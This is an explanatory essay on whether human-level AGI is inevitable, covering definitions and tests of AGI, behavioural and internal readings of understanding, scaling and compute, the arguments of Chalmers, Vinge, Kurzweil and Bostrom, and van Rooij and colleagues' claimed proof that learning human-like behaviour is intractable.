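# Whether AI will inevitably reach human-like general understanding, and what could prevent it

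## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Experts disagree about whether such a system already exists, but many people who work on AI treat its arrival as certain and argue only about the date. Defenders of this claim often cite evidence that supports only a weaker one, such as the fact that brains are physical objects or that this year's models outperform last year's.

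### Four claims about AGI

Someone who says that AGI "will happen" may mean that it is possible in principle, that it is feasible with the energy, chips, data and money people can obtain, that it is likely by some date, or that it is inevitable.

"Possible", "feasible", "likely" and "inevitable" mean different things, as the example of a neighbour who wants to build a sailing boat in the garage shows. The project is possible, since people have built such boats for centuries, but it may be unfeasible because the timber costs more than the neighbour will ever save. If the neighbour finds the money, the boat becomes feasible, but a launch next summer is unlikely if the neighbour works on it only one Sunday a month. Even if the work goes quickly and a launch next summer is 90 percent likely, it is not inevitable, because the neighbour could fall ill, sell the house or lose interest.

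An inevitable event must be possible and feasible, but it can be far off. The death of the sun, for example, is inevitable but will not happen this century. AGI could therefore be inevitable even if it arrives late, and an early date would be only weak evidence that it is inevitable.

Some people accept one of these claims without accepting the others. According to *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024), the physicist David Deutsch thinks that AGI must be possible but that current AI is, if anything, moving away from it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) accepts that AGI is possible and even likely, and disputes only that by 2043 it will do nearly all human work at or below the cost of human labor. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects even the first claim, arguing that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that AGI would have to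 reproduce.

The claim that AGI is inevitable is the hardest to prove, because its defender has to rule out every way the research could fail or stop, while a critic needs only one that has a real chance of happening. It is a stronger claim than even a very bold forecast, such as a 99 percent chance of AGI.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

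Since then the meaning has drifted. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) defines AGI as a hypothetical superintelligent agent, which raises the bar from matching people to far outdoing them. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) reports that the bar has also been lowered. In it, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with the first large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. On this view generality is separate from skill, so the first LLMs could be general while barely articulate, just as a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. That same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them named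 a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities drawn from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system reaches AGI at 100 percent. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills and economic value. A high total can conceal a missing ability, since a system with no lasting memory could still score 90 percent. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall but zero for storing new long-term memories.

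Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, but they don't combine the results into a single total. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can manage.

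Both schemes mostly measure what a system can do when it is tested. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's long-standing objection that this is skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. In keeping with Chollet's view, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This seems closer to what people find impressive about one another, but it is harder to test because it covers so many skills.

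*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more radical objection, that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it cannot amount to general intelligence. That may well be right about the word "general", but whether machines will come to match people is a separate question.

### Performance and comprehension

Human-like understanding is a grasp of things that carries over to new situations the way a person's does. On a behavioural reading, a system has this understanding if it performs as people do on new tasks. On an internal reading, understanding depends on whether the system works by anything like comprehension, and good performance is only evidence that it does.

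Most definitions of AGI are behavioural. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework did the same, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the framework does not require consciousness.

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching some symbols to others. By following the rules, Searle could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for intentionality, the property of thoughts by which they are about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia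 of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a wider conclusion, that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. The argument has drawn many replies, but if it succeeds, more chips and data will not give a computer understanding, however well its program performs.

Ned Block made a related point in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation in one enormous table. It would talk like a person, but only by looking up its replies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, observe that sceptics in effect treat LLMs as approximations of this machine.

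Block's table works as a thought experiment, but nobody could build it. With only ten sensible choices for each word, an exchange of 100 words has 10^100 versions, and the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. A real machine that copes with endless new conversations must use vastly less storage than the table, so it has to exploit some structure in what it has learned. Broad success on new tasks is therefore some evidence about how a machine works internally, but it does not settle how much those workings resemble human comprehension.

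Researchers can also look for understanding inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz, who take understanding to be a grasp of connections, discuss an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found an internal pattern that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they raised the pattern far above its normal strength, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This showed that the pattern shaped what the model wrote, rather than just accompanying mentions of the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also find that such mechanisms exist alongside cruder shortcuts, in a mixture unlike human thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates the behavioural evidence for linguistic understanding "extensive" but the evidence from mechanisms "sparse".

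The title question can thus have two correct answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that current models have functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Someone who agrees with Lin could expect machines to match people at every cognitive task and still doubt that they will understand as people do. The reverse is also possible, since a model might represent one subject very well but fail at most of what an ordinary adult does in a week. Forecasts, and the shortages that could prove them wrong, mainly concern the behavioural reading. The internal reading is also hard to test. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that no widely accepted test separates real understanding from its appearance.

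### Which tasks?

Even the behavioural reading is incomplete until someone specifies which tasks count. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) formalises this point mathematically and argues that the usual one-line definitions all fail. "Human-level" does not specify which humans, with what schooling and which tools. "Able to solve any problem" includes problems that no computer program can solve. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem, so one method can be better than another on some problems only by being worse on others.

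Majumdar's replacement is a statement with blanks to fill in, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). It reads: system A is an AGI relative to a set of tasks T, a mix μ that fixes how often each kind of task comes up, a scoring rule Π, and a budget B of computation, memory, time and tools. The system then has to meet nine conditions, which include adapting to a task, carrying over experience and knowing how confident to be. The simplest is breadth:

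P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The system must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching the pass mark θ on a task drawn at random from the mix, where δ is the maximum allowed failure rate.

Suppose that δ is 5 percent, and that a system passes 99 percent of written office tasks but only 60 percent of tasks that require learning an unfamiliar job over several months. If 95 percent of the mix is office work, the system passes about 97 percent of the time and meets the condition. If the mix is half and half, the same system passes less than 80 percent of the time and fails. Majumdar's first theorem generalizes this example. The short proof is to put all the weight on a task the system does well, then all of it on one it does badly.

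Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy AGI status. The theorem behind this supports a weaker claim, since it requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. The system in the example fails about 3 percent of the time and is allowed to fail 5 percent, so the mix must shift by at least two percentage points before the system loses its status. Only a system exactly at the limit could lose it through an arbitrarily small change. Another theorem holds that no program can correctly decide for every system whether it is an AGI. That would limit our ability to certify AGI, not to build it, and it matters little in practice when the task list and time budget are finite, because an examiner can run the system and count its failures.

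Whether an AI appears to have human-like general understanding can depend on how it is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9 percent when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

Majumdar calls AGI timelines a category error, because a date means nothing when nobody has specified the event. This is a fair criticism of loose talk, but it does not show that AGI will never come, and the problem is easy to fix by specifying the event. For example, "By 2035, a system that costs no more than an employee will complete 95 percent of the tasks on this list to the client's satisfaction" can turn out true or false. So can "AGI is inevitable", once its defender lists the tasks that a system must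 complete to count as AGI.

### How a model learns, and what it costs

An LLM is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers feed it text that software has split into words and word pieces, called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, developers train the model further on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Lin stresses that this later stage adjusts the same weights and does not add a filter on top of them.

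Running the model is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed while the model produces an answer one token at a time. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, it is usually because the product stored some text and put it back into the model's input.

Engineers measure the computation used to train and run a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days. Running the model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. About 30 billion such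 answers therefore use as much computation as training.

A scaling law relates training compute, the number of FLOP spent on training, to how well the model predicts text. In its simplest form:

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Because α is small, returns diminish steeply. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the removable error. A removable error of 1.00 falls to 0.80 with 10 times the compute, to 0.64 with 100 times and to 0.51 with 1,000 times. The first step takes 9 extra units of compute, the second 90 and the third 900, and each reduces the error by less than the one before. These laws are regularities in past experiments, not laws of nature. They also predict a model's error on text, not which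 tasks it will be able to do.

As of December 2026, the best models get nearly perfect scores on tests designed to be hard for machines, such as ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 percent. When GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent in September, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because games with fixed rules and definite goals do not capture how open-ended the real world is.

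## The argument that human-level AI will come, and its conditions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the most careful argument that human-level AI will come. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human and measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his term is close to the behavioural reading of AGI. His first premise is "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)". "Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is roughly something that stops people from building what they could have built.

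Most of Chalmers's argument concerns what might happen after human-level AI, when machines could design ever better machines in the runaway progress called the singularity. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this later stage requires implausible assumptions about growth. AGI could still arrive even if Thorstad is right, since progress might slow down afterwards. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) also separates the arrival of AGI from the singularity, and treats inevitability as a further thesis that needs its own arguments.

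### Copying the brain or repeating evolution

One way to get AI is to copy a brain in software. Chalmers starts from the premise "The human brain is a machine", by which he means a system of parts that interact according to laws, like every other organ. His next premise is "We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long)". Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. The last premise, "If we emulate this machine, there will be AI", is true almost by definition if intelligence is measured by behaviour, because the copy would behave like a person. Measuring intelligence this way also sets aside Searle's objection that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything.

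Other critics deny that a computer could reproduce the behaviour at all. The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that an artificial brain could use those same processes. This preserves the premise, but if Penrose is right, no amount of progress with ordinary chips will produce AGI. Chalmers thinks AI would be impossible only if something nonphysical influenced the brain and nobody could reproduce it. He sees little evidence for that but does not consider the question settled.

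The premise about capacity is weaker. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people can simulate physical processes as closely as they like, and that biology and computing show no sign of reaching a limit. The first point shows only that emulation is possible. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take more than nine months to perform one operation per atom, and a simulation at that level needs many operations per atom to cover a millionth of a billionth of a second. A practical emulation must therefore leave out nearly all the detail, and nobody knows how much it can leave out and still behave like a person.

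Chalmers's other argument does not depend on the details of the brain. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution did so, "then we can produce AI (before long)". Evolution had no foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same much faster.

This argument is good evidence that intelligence is possible, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to produce. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Our existence doesn't count against this, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone considering the question would live on that planet.

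In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He also listed machine learning as a possible route, and it has since gone much further than brain emulation or artificial evolution. The case for the premise about capacity is stronger now than in 2010, mostly because of existing systems, but it still shows only that the premise is likely to be true.

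### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops people or machines "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters involve the will to build AI. People may lose interest, or governments may use law, money or force to prevent it. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thinks it far from obvious that any will occur.

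Chalmers argues that human-level AI will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something that prevents an existing capacity from being exercised. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies after hearing Chalmers speak, complained that the phrase just means absent anything that might get in the way. That would make the argument empty, since anything will happen if nothing stops it, but Chalmers's definition is narrower. Suppose someone says that a kettle will boil, absent defeaters. A power cut would be a situational defeater, and a person switching the kettle off would be a motivational one. But if the kettle has no heating element, the claim is false, because the kettle never had the capacity to boil. Similarly, if no machine could emulate a brain, that would refute Chalmers's premise and would not count as a defeater.

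Shortages are harder to classify. If the world never has enough electricity to train an AGI, this could mean either that circumstances prevented people from using their capacity to build one or that they never had that capacity. Chalmers admits the line is blurry but says it matters little for his purposes. It also matters little for the claim that AGI is inevitable, since AGI fails to arrive in both cases.

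Chalmers assumes that people who can do something, want to do it and face no serious obstacle will do it, so his conclusion follows almost automatically once people have the capacity to build human-level AI. But he concludes only that AI will come "absent defeaters", and nothing in his argument justifies dropping that condition to claim that AGI is inevitable. Chalmers himself says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule defeaters out. Ruling them out would require evidence about wars, economies and governments.

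### Arguments from trends

SF Dictionary's *Singularity* traces the term to a January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote. He also mentioned something that could prevent this, though only as a plot device. An author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, he said, would need a nuclear war in between.

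Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast is broader than a forecast of AGI because he also counted computer networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, and biological improvements to the human mind, some of which could happen without AGI.

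In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) responds to the objection that trends end. He accepts that each technology improves exponentially only until it exhausts its potential, so its progress follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. But he argues that a new technology then takes over and begins another S-curve, so overall progress continues. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which used, in turn, electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend.

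Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one S-curve for endless growth. The mathematics explains why the dispute is so hard to settle. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate at level x is

g = r × (1 − x/K)

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. A technology at 1 percent of its ceiling still grows at 99 percent of its initial rate, so its record looks almost exactly like that of a technology with no ceiling. Modis has had trouble with ceilings too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92 percent and still rising.

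Kurzweil moves from "likely" to "inevitable" by claiming that when a technology reaches its limits, a shift to a new one occurs, "which enables exponential growth to continue". His evidence is four past shifts between five technologies, all successful. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for estimating whether a run will continue, then gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next shift succeeds and a 5 in 8 chance that the next three all do. These numbers are crude, but they are about as much as four cases can support. Kurzweil is also confident because he regards accelerating order as a pattern that runs from the Big Bang through life to technology. Fisher and Severini note that many critics consider this closer to religion than to science, and it is hard to see what observation could test it.

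Even a perfect forecast of hardware would not show that human-level AI will come, because faster and cheaper computers are not necessarily intelligent. Chalmers distrusted hardware trends because he thought software was the main bottleneck. Vinge also recognised the problem, writing in 1993 that we might never see a singularity if neurons compute far more than most people assume. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how software failures could end the hardware trend before it reaches any physical limit. Large software projects collapse, customers stop paying for hardware that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers then improve it more slowly.

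### Henry Adams's forecast for 2025

The American historian Henry Adams tried this kind of extrapolation more than a century ago, and enough time has now passed to check his forecast. In an essay dated January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams estimated that the power available to society had doubled ten times during the nineteenth century, an increase of about a thousandfold. He concluded that history moves through phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted.

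Adams's Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would then last about 17 years and the Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the date became about 2025. His calculation amounts to

T = E + √L + √√L

where E is the year in which the Mechanical Phase ends and L is its length in years. For the later date this gives 2000 + 20 + 4.5, or about 2025. The supposed law of history contributes only the last 24 years or so. The rest is Adams's own choice of when the phase ended, and moving that choice by a century moves the forecast by slightly more than a century.

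A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, so using months, the Electric Phase would last 60 months, or five years, and the Ethereal Phase less than eight months. Thought would have reached its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams finished the essay.

Adams's method deserves no credit for producing a date close to a period of very rapid AI progress. It gives 1905, 1921 or 2025 depending on arbitrary choices, and thought did not reach its limit in 2025. Adams was less dogmatic than his dates suggest, and allowed that the outcome might be an indefinitely long stationary period, in which "the current would merely cease to flow". He also imagined an ape trying to forecast its own future from the history of animals. The ape would hope to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, and would feel no need of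 a mind.

Kurzweil's curve is much better than this, because speed per dollar is a real quantity and does not depend on how he divides up history. But both arguments move from something that could be measured, such as horsepower or calculations, to something that could not, such as thought or intelligence. A trend in how well systems perform cognitive tasks would avoid that jump, though we would still need a reason to expect it to continue.

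### The argument from competition

In his 1993 paper, Vinge argues from competition rather than from the shape of any curve. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he writes, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

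Chalmers heard the same reasoning at West Point, the US military academy, when he discussed with cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent human-level or more advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. On this view, each side could build the technology even if it would prefer that nobody did, because it most fears that only its rival will have it.

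This is probably the best reply to motivational defeaters. It explains why a single company or country is unlikely to stop on its own, and why private doubts about AI need not slow anyone down. Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable strengthens the effect. If powerful competitors are convinced that AGI is coming, they race to be first, and the race makes AGI more likely. They suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be a large part of the reason.

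Vinge concludes that nobody will ever stop developing AI because nobody can safely stop alone. This follows only if rivals can never agree to stop together and check that the others have done so, which he asserts without argument. Chalmers is more cautious and says only that it is not obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

Competition also cannot create a capacity that people lack. Alchemists had a strong incentive to turn lead into gold, but centuries of trying did not make their methods work. Competition may not last, either, since companies compete for a prize only while they think they can win it, and the string of failures in Vinge's 2007 scenario would change their minds. Finally, although competition makes one kind of defeater less likely, it may make another more likely, because rivalry between armed states could cause a war large enough to end the research.

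### Bostrom's two conditions

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a particular date or exponential growth. He points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, we may have no idea where a traveller will be after one hour but still know that she will have reached her destination after five.

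Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained. Applied to AGI, this gives two conditions, that the work continues and that some possible technology can provide AGI. Fisher and Severini attribute two slightly more demanding conditions to Bostrom, that current trends continue indefinitely and that superintelligence proves feasible. In their reading, Bostrom considers both likely but thinks nobody can guarantee either in advance.

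The conjecture captures what seems right about the belief in inevitability. If a goal is attainable and people never stop working on it, it would be strange if they failed forever. A simple model makes the conditions visible. Let s be the probability that AGI is within reach at all. If it is, let p be the chance in each year that researchers succeed, and q the chance that research ends for good before they do. Then

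P(AGI ever arrives) = s × p / (p + q)

With illustrative values of 95 percent for s, 2 percent for p and 0.2 percent for q, the probability of AGI is about 86 percent. Waiting longer does not raise it, because the formula already covers all future years. It reaches 100 percent only if it is certain that AGI is within reach and that research never ends.

The model also assumes that the yearly chance of success stays the same. If it instead started at 10 percent and halved every year, because the easy ideas go first, the total chance could never exceed 20 percent, however long people kept trying. Bostrom allows for something like this. He says his conjecture would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that it stayed out of reach even after an indefinitely long effort, or if people could develop a technology but never did, although research in general went on. He has replies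 to the second worry, for instance that general progress may make a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough, but the conjecture remains unproven.

### Strong and weak belief

Fisher and Severini call people who think AI will transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. They count Kurzweil, Vinge (as of 1993) and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable", as strong transformationalists. Bostrom is their example of a weak one.

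Vinge later moved towards the weak position. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) calls the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. He repeated that judgement in 2007. The qualification about catastrophe is much like Chalmers's "absent defeaters".

Fisher and Severini suspect that people who hold the weak position rely on the strong one more than they admit. In a 2014 book, Bostrom relied on surveys in which experts expected human-level machines by about the middle of the century. In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. People who attend AGI conferences tend to believe that AGI will come, so this is a fair criticism of the dates. But Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who expects AGI soon must assume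 exponential progress. The claim that AGI will arrive some day does not require that assumption, because slow progress would suffice if it lasted long enough.

Whichever argument it uses, the strong position needs the final premise in the table below to be certain.

| Premise | Where it appears | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a machine | Chalmers, emulation | Something nonphysical affects behaviour, and nobody can reproduce it |
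| People will be able to emulate the brain | Chalmers, emulation | A working copy needs more detail than anyone can measure or compute |
| People can produce what evolution produced | Chalmers, evolution | Intelligence took extreme luck, or a history too complex to repeat |
| A new computing technology replaces each exhausted one | Kurzweil | One technology reaches its ceiling and has no successor, or demand for better hardware dries up |
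| More computing power leads to AGI | Vinge and Kurzweil | Nobody ever finds the right software |
| Rivals will never stop | Vinge | Rivals agree to stop and can check on one another, or they lose faith in the prize |
| Continued research eventually yields every important capability that is possible | Bostrom | AGI is possible but too hard for any length of effort, or people never pursue it far enough |
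| No defeater ever stops the research for good | Every argument for inevitability | A war, a collapse, a lasting shortage or a lasting decision ends the work before it succeeds |

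## The claim that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable

Chalmers, Bostrom and others who argue that AGI will come assume that people can eventually acquire the capacity to build it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody will acquire it soon through machine learning from human data, the method AI companies rely on. A valid proof would weaken the inevitability claim more than any defeater could, because a defeater only stops people from using a capacity they have.

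For the sake of argument, van Rooij and colleagues assume that the mind is a computer program, whereas Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that mathematics can adequately model human intelligence at all. If the mind is a program, at least one program behaves just as people do, but van Rooij and colleagues claim that nobody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

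### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the input in bits. A problem is intractable if every method needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n, as 2^n does.

Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish 2^60 steps in about a third of a second. They would need about 10,000 years for 2^100 steps and more than 10^64 years for 2^300. A method that takes n³ steps needs only 27 million when n is 300, which a phone can easily handle. Faster hardware hardly helps a method that takes 2^n steps, since a thousandfold increase in speed allows only ten more bits.

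Researchers can rarely prove outright that a problem is intractable, so they usually compare it with other problems. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how NP-hardness became a sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable in the general case. An NP-hard problem can still have many easy cases. Treating NP-hard problems as intractable also assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no fast method for solving them. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

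### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any machine learning method, present or future, at no cost. The data have no errors or bias, and each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Real engineers work under much worse conditions, since they mostly train on text from the internet and often cannot tell who wrote it or in what circumstances. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if Ingenia's task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

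They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia receives a memory limit K and a way of sampling from a data distribution D, the pattern of probabilities that generates the pairs. The task is to find a description L_A, no longer than K, of a program A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr_{s∼D_n}[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits |
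| D_n | The data distribution for situations of that size |
| A(s) | What the program does in situation s |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | The behaviours that a person might display in situation s |
| δ(n) | The minimum chance that Ingenia's attempt succeeds |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the program must beat chance |

Vertical bars give the number of items in a set, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The program must do something human-like a little more often than that.

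The bar is very low, because δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. Suppose d is 1, n is 100, and each situation allows two behaviours, only one of them human. Ingenia then succeeds if one training run in 100 produces a program that is right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Such a program would fall far short of AGI, but if even this is intractable, so is anything better.

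The paper also grants that a good enough program exists within the memory limit and that it may run quickly. All the difficulty therefore lies in finding that program.

### The proof

The proof uses an abstract problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing in particular to do with people. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, a label of 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true. In the perfect case, an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly. In the chance case, no program of that size is right with a probability above

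1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the margin over one half is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). The solver has to decide which case holds.

Telling perfection from guesswork is hard because the solver sees only the samples, and the program behind them may work like a cipher. The labels then look like coin tosses unless the solver has the key, which makes every label predictable. Trying every program is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10^90 programs of 300 bits. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

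The remaining step is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and train a program on the samples.
2. Test the program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
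4. If the best program clearly beats 50 percent, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so the method finds one at least occasionally. If it succeeds in one run out of 100, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is below one in 20,000. A million test samples per program are plenty to tell 51 percent from 50. In the chance case no program of the permitted size can beat 50 percent by a noticeable margin, so the method cannot produce one that does. The whole procedure is fast if the learning method is fast. But no fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. This result is called the Ingenia theorem.

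### The claim that resources would run out first

Van Rooij and colleagues argue from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, arguing that assembling the pieces quickly would be a tractable way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

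In a press release for the paper, Guest said that natural resources would run out before anyone reached AGI in this way. More recently, van Rooij and Guest wrote in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die out before people create AGI. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

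These statements are based on the theorem and the assumption that ordinary human situations are complex enough for the required computation to become astronomical, not on any measurement of electricity, minerals or the cost of training. The theorem cannot support that assumption, because it describes how computation grows with the size of a problem, not how much computation any particular size requires. One intractable problem might take 2^n steps and another 2^(n/1000). When n is 10,000, the first takes about 10^3010 steps and the second about a thousand. Even if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the theorem allows, we could not infer from the theorem whether the resources would run out before or after AGI.

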